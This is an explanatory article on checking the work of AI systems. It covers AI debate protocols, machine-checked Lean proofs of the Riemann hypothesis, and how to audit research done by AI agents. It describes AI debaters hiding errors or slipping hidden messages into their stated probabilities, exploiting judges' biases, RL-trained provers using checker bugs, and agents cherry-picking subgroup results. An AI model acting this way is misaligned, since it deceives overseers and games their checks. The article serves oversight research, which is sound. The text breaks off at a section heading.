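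Even for stable arguments, the theorem guarantees only that Alice's best strategy over many questions is to answer nearly all of them correctly, not that the judge will reach the right verdict in any particular debate. An adversary would care which questions she gets wrong. To guarantee that Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly in five rounds of debate with a ρ of 4, the theorem requires her to have a stable argument, and to know the answers to all its sub-claims, on all but about 1 question in 400,000.

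The guarantee also depends on the order of play. Irving and colleagues had hoped that honesty would prevail in every Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The newer theorem concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his best response. It guarantees that some Bob can hold a given Alice to account, but he may need to be different for each Alice. Developers would therefore have to update Bob several times for each update to Alice. The theorem would offer no protection if Alice later did something Bob had no chance to adapt to.

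### Correct verdicts from slanted evidence

All of these protocols aim to get the right verdict, but a judge can learn other things from a debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe, which is true. Many pieces of evidence would show this, but the debater chooses those that hint at neglected maintenance. The judge then forms a view about who is to blame, which nobody debated.

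Holland and colleagues analyse this in the version of doubly-efficient debate where Alice states probabilities. She can shift each one slightly up or down to convey a message. Suppose each of 10,000 steps has a yes-or-no outcome with a true probability of 50%, and the protocol draws each outcome using the probability Alice states. She states 51% throughout to suggest neglect and 49% otherwise. If Bob can't object to errors that small, the record will contain about 5,100 or 4,900 yeses, and anyone who knows what to look for can read her message correctly about 98% of the time.

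The researchers prove that small enough shifts barely affect Alice's chance of winning, while the information those shifts carry builds up as the debate gets longer. The researchers measure how much information the record contains, not whether a judge would notice or believe it. The bridge example therefore illustrates how a debate could mislead someone about a side issue, but the theorem doesn't show how often that would happen with people.

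As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob object when Alice's probabilities are off in the same direction over many rounds, even if each error is too small to challenge. Looking at 100 rounds together lets him catch a steady shift about a tenth the size of the smallest he could catch in one round, but the judge has more to check. They claim only that this limits the strategy they studied. Alice could still raise her probabilities in odd-numbered rounds and lower them in even-numbered ones, so that the errors cancel out in the average.

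## Arguments that stay true when some of their parts are wrong

Prover-estimator debate works only for stable arguments, whose conclusions hold despite small errors in their sub-claims. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen, October 2026) uses the same condition to calculate how much of an argument a verifier has to check. This is the most exact answer available, and it depends mainly on how the parts of an argument support its conclusion.

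### Sixty papers out of 90, or 50 out of 99

In the paper's running example, an AI system, again called Alice, carries out a social science project and claims that one of its statistical assumptions is sound. Everyone agrees to accept the claim if a majority of the published papers in the field are correct and support it.

Suppose Alice claims that most of the 90 papers in a field support her, and says which 60 do. If her claim is false, at most 45 do, so she has misreported at least 15 of the 60. A verifier who picks one of the 60 at random and studies it properly has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching her. With eleven such picks, the chance is at least 95%, and the same would be true in a field of 90,000 papers if she cited the same proportion of them.

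Now suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 50 support her. A single misreported paper could have turned a minority of 49 into a majority, and the verifier would have to read 48 of the 50 for a 95% chance of finding it.

Alice can't solve this problem by exaggerating. If 50 papers support her and she reports 66, then 16 of those reports are false, and one random check exposes her about a quarter of the time. Li and colleagues therefore let the verifier reject any claim that rests on too narrow a margin, including some true ones.

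### Fractional block sensitivity

Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, distinguishes these two cases. It depends on Alice's answer to each part of an argument and the rule that combines those answers into a conclusion. A set of parts is a *sensitive block* if reversing all of Alice's answers in it would reverse the conclusion.

ρ is the solution to a linear program, which means finding the largest or smallest possible total under constraints that are themselves simple sums. There are two versions, and they always give the same number:

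- Give every sensitive block *B* a weight *w*(*B*) of at least zero, so that the blocks containing any one part weigh at most 1 in total. ρ is the largest possible value of Σ *w*(*B*).
- Give every part *i* a weight *t*(*i*) of at least zero, so that the parts in any one sensitive block weigh at least 1 in total. ρ is the smallest possible value of Σ *t*(*i*).

A cheat can use the block weights to choose a sensitive block at random and make its parts wrong, so that each part is wrong with probability at most 1/ρ. A verifier can use the part weights to choose one part at random to check, and will find an error with probability at least 1/ρ, whichever sensitive block the cheat has chosen.

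With 60 supporting papers out of 90, every sensitive block contains at least 15 of the 60. Splitting the 60 into four groups of 15 and giving each group a weight of 1 gives a total of 4. Giving each of the 60 papers a weight of 1/15 also gives a total of 4. The total of any valid block weights is at most the total of any valid part weights, so both totals are optimal and ρ is 4.

If a conclusion needs all *q* of its parts, each part is a sensitive block by itself. Every block and every part can then have a weight of 1, so ρ is *q*. For the claim that rests on 50 papers out of 99, ρ is 50.

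The verifier can also use the weights to decide which part to check. Suppose Alice's conclusion needs the majority of 60 out of 90 papers and also needs one dataset to be genuine. The dataset gets a weight of 1 and each supporting paper still gets 1/15, so ρ is 5. The verifier should check the dataset one time in five and a random supporting paper the rest of the time. Choosing evenly among all 91 parts would miss a forged dataset 90 times out of 91.

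### Following one claim down

Real arguments have several layers, since whether a paper is correct is itself a complicated question. Li and colleagues' protocol follows one path down through the layers, with Bob as the second debater:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She breaks it into sub-claims and answers each of them. If the agreed rule doesn't turn these answers into her original answer, she loses.
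3. Bob calculates ρ for this step. If it is above the agreed limit, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob draws one sub-claim at random, using the part weights, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
5. After *d* levels, a person judges the sub-claim they have reached. Alice wins if the person agrees with her.

To prove this, suppose Alice's answer at some level is wrong. Correcting all the sub-claims she answered wrongly would reverse her conclusion, because the rule turns entirely correct answers into a correct conclusion. Those sub-claims therefore form a sensitive block, so their total weight is at least 1. The total weight of all the sub-claims is at most ρ, so Bob draws one from the block with a probability of at least 1/ρ. Alice is then defending a wrong answer one level down, where the same reasoning applies. Over *d* levels, she loses with a probability of at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*.

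With a ρ of 4 and five levels, one run has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a wrong claim, and about 3,070 runs raise that chance to 95%. If each claim has 99 parts, a person checking the full argument would have to judge 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, claims at the lowest level.

The amount of checking needed depends heavily on the margin. The table covers the case where Alice reports the same share of support at each of five levels, with many papers at each level.

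| Share said to support the claim | ρ | Chance that one run catches a wrong claim, at least | Runs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 1 in 32 | 95 |
| 75% | 3 | 1 in 243 | 730 |
| 67% | 4 | 1 in 1,024 | 3,070 |
| 60% | 6 | 1 in 7,776 | 23,300 |
| 55% | 11 | 1 in 161,051 | 482,000 |

Extra levels are also expensive. Ten levels with a ρ of 4 would take about three million runs.

The protocol copes with obfuscated arguments because Bob never needs to know which sub-claim is false. An argument that a number has no factor in any of ten ranges needs all ten sub-claims, so its ρ is 10, and the protocol rejects it at the first step if the limit is 4. Prover-estimator debate handles the same class of arguments, but its guarantee holds on average over many questions, and Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. The newer protocol's guarantee covers every individual question, and honest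 play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

An honest Alice with a true claim always wins if she can find a breakdown within the limit and knows the answers to all its sub-claims. An expert who is right for reasons they can't break down in this way will lose.

### Why other procedures can't do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that this number of questions is close to the minimum, even for a verifier who can see the whole argument, choose each question based on earlier answers, talk to Alice freely and get help from an honest Bob. If every step has a ρ of at least 4 and there are five levels, being right 95% of the time takes at least 922 questions about the claims at the bottom. In general, a verifier who is wrong with probability ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ*ᵈ* questions.

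To see why, suppose we again divide the 60 supporting papers into four groups of 15. However the verifier spreads the questions, at least one group gets no more than a quarter of them, and a cheat who knows the verifier's habits can put the errors there. At the next level down, the cheat does the same within each paper in that group. After five levels, the errors are among claims that together receive at most 1/1,024 of the verifier's questions.

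The bound limits the total number of questions that Bob and the judge ask. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement for the same argument, but the debaters would have to work through all 9.5 billion claims.

The bound assumes that the claims at the bottom are all different, since otherwise one answer could settle many of them. It also treats human judgement as a black box, so the only way to learn what a person would say about a claim is to ask. Li and colleagues conclude that a better protocol would have to drop the black-box assumption. They doubt that the known mathematical methods could work with people, because using them would be like reading the code behind a person's judgements.

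The assumption is rather strict as a description of people. Someone who rejects one paper for its tiny sample will probably reject the next one for the same reason. A verifier could use such patterns to ask fewer questions, but an adversary would then look for exceptions to them.

### Removing the second debater

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects to debate's assumptions that the two AI systems have equal abilities and a real incentive to argue against each other, and that one of them tells the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi worry most about the last assumption because it rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

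This criticism is weaker against Li and colleagues' protocol. Bob only solves a linear program and draws a sub-claim at random, so an ordinary program that the verifier trusts could replace him.

Chen and colleagues do without a second debater. They call a procedure that asks a person many questions and combines the answers ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the answers never changes the result. The AI system carries out the procedure, lists every question with its answer, and commits to the list with a hash so it can't change the list later. It then gives a short cryptographic proof that the listed answers lead to its result. The verifier opens 2/ε random entries and asks a person those questions.

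If a robust procedure's result is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must be wrong. The chance that all 2/ε opened entries are right is then at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 14%. Opening 3/ε entries brings it below 5%. A procedure that tolerates 1% wrong answers therefore needs about 300 checks to get below 5%, whether it has ten thousand questions or ten million.

This guarantee holds only against a system that can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give versions that hold against one with unlimited computing power, but these need more checks when later questions depend on earlier answers.

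Checking entries evenly is simpler than using weights, but it can take many more checks. In the dataset example, one wrong answer out of 91 can reverse the conclusion, so ε is below 1/91 and the verifier needs more than 91 checks on Chen and colleagues' scale, compared with a ρ of 5. In the five-level argument with two-thirds majorities, errors in 1 of every 7,776 bottom-level claims can overturn the conclusion. Sampling evenly would take about 23,300 checks instead of 3,070, because many of the checks would fall on papers that Alice never cited as support.

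The verifier must also have a full description of the procedure from the start, while Li and colleagues let Alice invent the breakdown as she goes. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify a task that nobody knows how to do.

### When every answer matters

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) prove in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that some procedures have no quick check, so robustness can be necessary. They model the source of answers as a random oracle, which answers each new question at random and repeats its answer if asked again. For some procedures with *t* steps, no verifier facing a single AI system can use a number of questions that grows more slowly than *t*. This holds even if the verifier can interrogate the system over many rounds and the system's computing power is limited.

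For example, a procedure might answer a million unrelated yes-or-no questions and output whether the number of yeses is even. Changing any one answer changes the result, so a verifier who skips a question can't be sure the result is right.

An honest opponent would solve the problem by pointing to the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues show that mathematical structure can also help if the answers follow a low-degree polynomial. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so a false line differs from the true one almost everywhere. Similarly, two different polynomials of degree *D* agree on at most *D* points.

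In this protocol, the AI system commits to one polynomial that encodes all the questions and another that encodes all the answers. The verifier picks a random point and asks the oracle a single question at that point. With a million questions, an oracle of degree 100 and a number system with 2¹²⁸ values, false answers would have about a 3 in 10³¹ chance of passing, as long as the cryptography is secure.

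A database can be turned into such a polynomial, so this could work for claims about a fixed set of records. But the random point will almost never correspond to a record in the database, and something trustworthy has to calculate the polynomial's value there. The method makes no sense for human answers, because nobody can say what the answer is at a point between two questions.

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, suggest that the source, such as a doctor or laboratory, digitally sign each answer. The verifier then doesn't have to ask again to confirm that the AI system used genuine answers. This works even if every answer matters. However, the source must still answer every question in the procedure, so signing saves only the verifier's time. It is more useful for laboratory tests and databases than for scarce human judgement.

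### Which arguments tolerate errors

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect a conclusion to be stable when it rests on many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in empirical science and legal argument. Conclusions supported by a large majority of independent studies are stable in this way, but the result of an individual study may not be. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) shows that removing less than 1% of the data reverses some results from high-profile economics papers, including results with little apparent statistical uncertainty. A cheat who could alter data as well as remove it would probably need to change even fewer data points.

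Such a result isn't robust in Chen and colleagues' sense unless ε is below 1%, but its ρ may still be small. The verifier can concentrate on a few data points if those are known to be the only ones that can reverse the result, as with the dataset, but it has no such shortcut if many different sets of points could each reverse it. Finding out which case applies is hard because there are far too many subsets to try. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) investigates how the usual fast approximations can miss the subsets that would reverse a result.

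Arguments that need all their parts are the worst case, unless they have very few parts. Breaking a proof into two halves gives a ρ of only 2, but a proof with a million steps takes about 20 rounds of halving. Since 2²⁰ is about a million, the verifier does as much work as it would by checking every step.

One of Chen and colleagues' examples has the same problem. They imagine checking a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct, so one bad passage makes the whole contract wrong. If the contract has 10,000 passages, ε is below 1/10,000 and the verifier needs more than 10,000 checks.

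One suggestion is that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer of several people. This protects against people's occasional mistakes, but it makes the AI system's answers no easier to check. If the procedure asks five people about each of 10,000 passages, it has 50,000 answers, and three wrong ones about the same passage are enough to change the result. Three in 50,000 is a smaller share than the one in 10,000 that would be enough with one person per passage, so the verifier needs about 16,700 checks instead of 10,000.

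Adding separate lines of argument doesn't help against an adversary either if each one is long. Suppose Alice offers nine independent proofs of a claim, each with 1,000 steps, and only one has to be valid for the claim to hold. She can hide one mistake in each proof, and checking one random step still has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing her. The extra proofs do protect against honest mistakes, which are unlikely to occur in all nine. To catch deliberate ones, the verifier needs shorter arguments or wider margins.

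Nobody has measured how many useful arguments meet these conditions. Chen and colleagues list it as a question for future experiments.

### When people judge wrongly

As Zhang and colleagues point out, formal analyses of this kind treat human judgements as the definition of what is correct. In practice, even rare mistakes by judges would cause trouble. If judges are wrong 1% of the time, they would rule against an honest Alice about 31 times in 3,070 runs, whereas a well-hidden false claim might add only three rulings against her. A rule that rejects Alice's claim after a single loss would therefore reject nearly every true claim.

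To guard against scattered errors, the verifier can ask four more people whenever a judge rules against Alice, then take the majority of the five. If Alice is honest, this adds about 120 judgements to the original 3,070, and she wrongly loses about 2% of the time, provided the judges' mistakes are independent.

If people share a misconception, asking more people only confirms it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* uses the term "judge hacking" for AI systems learning to exploit people's biases and prior beliefs. Alice could steer every line of her argument towards claims that people reliably get wrong, and all 3,070 runs would then end in her favour.

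The UK AI Security Institute's post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a defence against such errors, assuming that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which. One debater, Bob, may overrule human answers on at most that fraction of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the other debater, Alice, can win exactly when she has an argument that still holds whichever questions, up to that fraction, people got wrong.

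It is hard to decide which set of questions to measure people's accuracy on. People might be right about 99.9% of the questions they normally meet, while the questions a debate ends on all come from the other 0.1%. Developers can see which questions trained debaters lead to, but they would still have to show that people answer those correctly.

It is also unclear how to choose ε. Where more time and expertise produce better answers, developers could give a sample of questions to teams of specialists and use their answers to see how often ordinary judges were wrong. Otherwise, the post suggests raising ε until the protocol stops being useful, then lowering it a little. The result would be the largest error rate at which the protocol is still useful, but people's real error rate may be much higher.

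A commenter on the post raises the opposite worry, that Bob's power would defeat sound arguments. Suppose ε is 1 in 1,000, and 1 in 10,000 questions is about a certain drug. If Bob chooses what to overrule after seeing the topic, he can reverse every human answer about the drug, so Alice can't use those answers to prove the drug works.

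## The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Checking a sample of steps reveals little about whether a mathematical proof is correct, but a computer can check every step if someone writes the proof in a formal language. In November 2026, mathematicians accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis this way, though nobody had read it.

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers that encodes the distribution of the primes. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. If so, the number of primes below any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

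On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude, in about 17 million lines of Lean code. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that the code has 175,187 files, around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. The accompanying four-page note describes the mathematics only in fragments, and Alpöge admits in it that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He and Claude also drafted a prose version, but he chose not to publish it because it ran past 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day.

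The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### Why a small program can check a huge proof

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a formal proof is checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says the main reason to write such proofs in Lean is Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that any new proof can build on.

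Lean treats a proof of "A implies B" as a function that turns a proof of A into a proof of B. When a proof applies that function to an argument, the kernel checks that the argument proves A, not just a similar statement, before accepting the result as a proof of B. Every step must follow one of a fixed set of rules like this. Once the kernel has accepted a lemma, later steps can use it without checking it again.

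Finding the right step may take years or a very capable AI system, but checking it requires only the rule and the pieces it combines. The kernel therefore needs no number theory, and a longer proof mostly just takes longer to check. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checker went through the whole proof in 28 minutes on a large computer and another in just over three. Long calculations in five of the 175,187 files exceeded one checker's default limit, but those files passed when Sutherland raised it.

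Lean also includes many programs that help people and AI systems write proofs. Nobody has to trust these, because the kernel rejects any invalid step they produce.

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a Xena blog post from eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. Does the formal statement match the intended one? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

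### Whether the statement is the right one

Buzzard gives an example of a formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3. The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is worse, since the kernel will accept the proof. In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict each other and anything follows from them. For example, it is a theorem that every whole number greater than 5 and less than 3 equals 17. No number meets both conditions, so there is no counterexample.

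Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found a theorem of this kind in CombiBench, a set of problems for testing AI systems. An early version of one problem needed *N* to be the smallest period of a sequence, so it assumed that no smaller number was a period. But 0 is always a smaller period, because every sequence repeats after zero steps, so nothing satisfies the assumption. An AI system could therefore prove the statement in a line or two without doing any of the intended mathematics.

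An audit of five widely used Lean benchmarks covered 13 versions and about 10,000 problems in all. Its automatic checkers produced 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with machine-checked proof of a fault, such as a counterexample or a contradiction in the assumptions. Many warnings concerned Lean's arithmetic, in which 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers and anything divided by 0 is 0. Several versions contain the same problems and some warnings are false alarms, so these counts aren't error rates. The checkers also can't detect a statement that is provable but easier than the original, such as one that leaves out half of a two-part question. Correcting the faults raised some AI systems' scores and lowered others.

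A careful reader can catch many of these mistakes, but some statements are very long once their definitions are included. Buzzard's example is a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Understanding its formal statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence for the statement is that someone has proved it. This is reasonable, but a proof doesn't rule out every faulty definition. If a definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and couldn't be proved, but if it let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would be weaker and still provable.

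The Riemann hypothesis is a much easier case. Its formal statement in Mathlib takes two lines:

- Let *s* be a complex number at which the zeta function equals zero.
- If *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, and *s* is not 1, then the real part of *s* is ½.

The formula uses *n* + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and the list of exceptions starts at −2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point.

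The statement also depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, where a mistake would be harder to see. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described both the definition and the statement 16 months before Alpöge's release, so neither he nor Claude could have written them to suit the proof. The same project proved a classical theorem about primes, which would have been difficult with a faulty definition.

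Volunteers then found a way to test the statement without relying on the zeta function at all. Maier reports that they combined the new proof with an existing formal one to derive Robin's inequality, which mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. For every whole number *n* above 5,040, it says that

the sum of the divisors of *n* < *e*^γ · *n* · ln(ln *n*),

where *e*^γ is about 1.781. For example, the divisors of 10,080 add up to 39,312, just below the limit of about 39,877. Someone who distrusts Mathlib's definition of the zeta function can read this statement instead, which needs only divisors, logarithms and one constant.

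Alpöge's release also proves a generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe, for instance, how many primes end in 7. The communities' certificate covers only the original hypothesis. Sutherland's checks cover both, and he notes that mathematicians often use the name "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for a much broader family of functions than these. The definitions behind the generalised result also need more scrutiny. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, the release itself defines the four generalised statements, while the original hypothesis comes from Mathlib. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to an explanation of why those four statements have their intended meaning.

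### Whether the code proves that statement

Compiling the code mostly requires a large enough computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and he made no claims about the proof until the company lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof, and all got the same file of raw proof steps.

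A proof can compile without proving the theorem it claims to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug that could make older versions of Lean report success for a theorem the kernel had never checked. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI system trained by reinforcement learning, depended on this bug. Even without a bug, a file can prove less than it seems to. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem at all. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could easily have assumed so.

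A program called Comparator, from the organisation that develops Lean, checks for this. The verifier gives it a trusted file containing only the statement, along with the producer's proof. It accepts the proof only if:

1. the theorem proved is identical to the trusted statement, and so is every definition it depends on;
2. the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms;
3. the kernel accepts the whole proof when Comparator runs it again from scratch.

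The first condition stops a producer from proving a similar theorem instead, or from redefining the zeta function so that the hypothesis becomes trivial. The second stops the producer from adding the conclusion as an axiom. The third matters because Lean code can switch off the kernel's checks while it compiles.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses Comparator for a benchmark of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, which an AI system must prove or disprove in Lean. All of them were open when the benchmark was assembled, so there is no answer key. The AI system works on one isolated machine and Comparator runs on another, so the AI system can't change the result by tampering with its own copy of Lean. Lean code can run other programs during compilation, so Comparator compiles the submission in a sandbox and decides the result outside it. Verification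 still depends on trusting the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox. Comparator also can't detect a wrong statement in the trusted file, so Bloom reviewed the 18 statements that an AI system had translated into Lean for the benchmark.

Volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and imported only Mathlib. Comparator and a second tool confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement. Sutherland found that the release's copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one. The checks of the proof itself used the file of raw steps. That file contains no programs to run, so any malicious code in the original files could not have affected these checks.

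### Whether it exploits a bug in the kernel

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture that was wrong even though Lean's kernel had accepted it. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1.

De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check part of one complicated kind of definition. A producer could hide an invalid expression there and use it to prove a contradiction, from which any theorem follows. Three days after the disproof appeared, another programmer reduced it to a short example and reported the bug. Lean's developers fixed it within an hour.

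The disproof had also passed nanoda, a separately written checker, even though nanoda did inspect the part that Lean's kernel skipped. The version of nanoda used was a week old and had a bug, unrelated to Lean's, that happened to let the invalid expression through. Kumar thinks this was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen a public report of nanoda's bug.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, takes the episode as evidence against relying on second checkers. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed, and he compared storing proofs for them to towing a spare car that also breaks down. His objection is now somewhat weaker. De Moura reports that a search with an AI system specialised in security found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. But developers found these mistakes by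 looking for them, not because nanoda had rejected a proof in normal use. In the Collatz case, one proof exploited unrelated bugs in both checkers, which still shows why two checkers are less than twice as safe against a producer that knows both.

Lean's developers responded by shipping more checkers with Lean. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how they differ.

| Checker | Origin | What it adds |
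|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Lean's developers | The standard that the others follow |
| nanoda | Written separately in another language, Rust | Unlikely to contain the same programming mistakes |
| lean4lean | Closely follows the official kernel's design | A proof of its correctness, unfinished as of October |
| con-leche | Written in Lean by Claude, under close supervision | A proof that it never accepts a contradiction |
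| con-ron | Translation of con-leche into Rust | Protection against bugs in Lean's own compiler |

The proof for con-leche shows that everything it accepts can be interpreted in ordinary set theory. So if set theory is consistent, nothing con-leche accepts can contain a contradiction. This also addresses the worry that Lean's rules might be faulty even if the kernel applies them perfectly.

This is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked con-leche's proof. A kernel bug would undermine that proof only if the proof depended on the bug, which seems unlikely. Claude also wrote the checker and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Sutherland and Rubinstein used Claude to run their checks. That would be a serious weakness if people had to take Claude's word for the result, but they can rerun the checks themselves, and the official kernel and nanoda both predate this work.

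All five checkers accepted the Riemann proof. The released version of con-leche gave no verdict because it didn't support one definition in the proof, so Sutherland had to use a newer version.

It is less clear how likely an AI system is to attack a kernel without being told to. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, had not seen one do so (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect systems trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any loophole that increases their reward. Their example, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, involved a bug outside the kernel, so the two views are compatible. Training on accepted proofs could also lead a system to a bug by accident.

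The size of projects may become a problem for proof checking before dishonesty does. De Moura mentions a Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says the current way of running separate checkers can't handle projects that large.

### A readable proof on the same day

A few hours after Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a different proposed proof of the generalised hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Vakil wrote in *Hurried Announcement* (2026) that the mathematician Brian Conrad had studied it closely for months, and that it was looking good so far. The plan had been for Masullo to spend a year at Stanford polishing it before an announcement.

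In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports that the draft was 940 pages long. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had written to him about problems they had found with the help of AI models.

Masullo's draft was far shorter than Alpöge's proof, and experts could follow it, but after months of reading they had not settled whether it was right. Someone still has to judge whether each reported problem is real and whether Masullo can repair it. A Lean version would have exposed any gap, because the kernel rejects any incomplete step.

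### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

The checks on Alpöge's proof established that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not why. That is enough for some purposes. For example, thousands of published results that assume the hypothesis no longer depend on an unproved assumption.

Mathematicians also want to understand a proof so they can use its ideas elsewhere. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three AI-assisted results released that day by how far people have "digested" them. A fluid-flow result with a human-readable proof comes first, and the Riemann proof comes last. Maier wrote two days later that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end.

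The mathematician Benjamin Friedman made a stricter argument about OpenAI's results a week before the release, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes claims that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", because he doesn't know that a result is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. He is right that most people who accept the Riemann proof are trusting software they haven't inspected. But this authority is unusual because anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory and a few dozen processor cores can repeat the fastest check in minutes, and anyone can write a new checker to look for mistakes in the old ones.

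People have begun to work out how the argument is structured. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) divides it into one hard estimate and two familiar steps. The estimate shows that certain weighted sums over the primes stay below a limit across long ranges. No zero can have real part greater than ½, because it would eventually push those sums over the limit. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs any nontrivial zero with real part less than ½ with one whose real part is greater than ½, so all the nontrivial zeros must have real part ½. Volunteers have checked separately in Lean that the last two steps follow from the estimate. Explaining why the estimate holds is much harder, since it draws on large parts of modern number theory.

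Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page explanation, with help from three AI systems, in the style of a traditional paper. As of 22 November, it reduced the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but did not fully prove any of them. The Lean proof doesn't certify such an explanation, which could misdescribe the argument even though the theorem is true. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the Lean proof of another OpenAI result doesn't correspond to the written proof it accompanies.

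Formal checking makes it safer to simplify a proof. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version that proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than one two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein ran Comparator on it against the same statements, so mathematicians didn't have to compare it with the first proof or referee it again. After five hours, the new version had passed with the official kernel, a hardened version of that kernel and the four other checkers. Sernau and colleagues also posted an edition of about 300,000 lines for people to read.

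## Research carried out by AI agents

A Lean proof comes with an exact statement of what it has to prove, but most research doesn't. Suppose an AI agent analyses a trial of a new blood-pressure drug and hands over a paper, its code and the data. According to the paper, the drug helped women over 60 at rural clinics, with a p-value of 0.003. This means that if the drug did nothing for these women, chance would produce a difference at least this large only 3 times in 1,000. Running the code gives the same p-value.

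Now suppose the drug does nothing for anyone, and the agent tested 200 subgroups before it wrote the paper. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, which happens by chance in 5% of tests, so about ten of the 200 subgroups will look significant. If the tests are independent, the lowest p-value will be 0.003 or less about 45% of the time.

The agent can report one of these subgroups in a paper that contains no errors. If another agent had chosen the same subgroup before seeing any data and run only that test, its result would be strong evidence. The two agents could hand over identical files, so a verifier cannot distinguish the cases by reading the files, however carefully. The verifier needs a record of all the analyses, or data from new patients. A deep check of research therefore has to cover how the agent produced the paper as well as the paper itself.

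### Sound analyses chosen for their results

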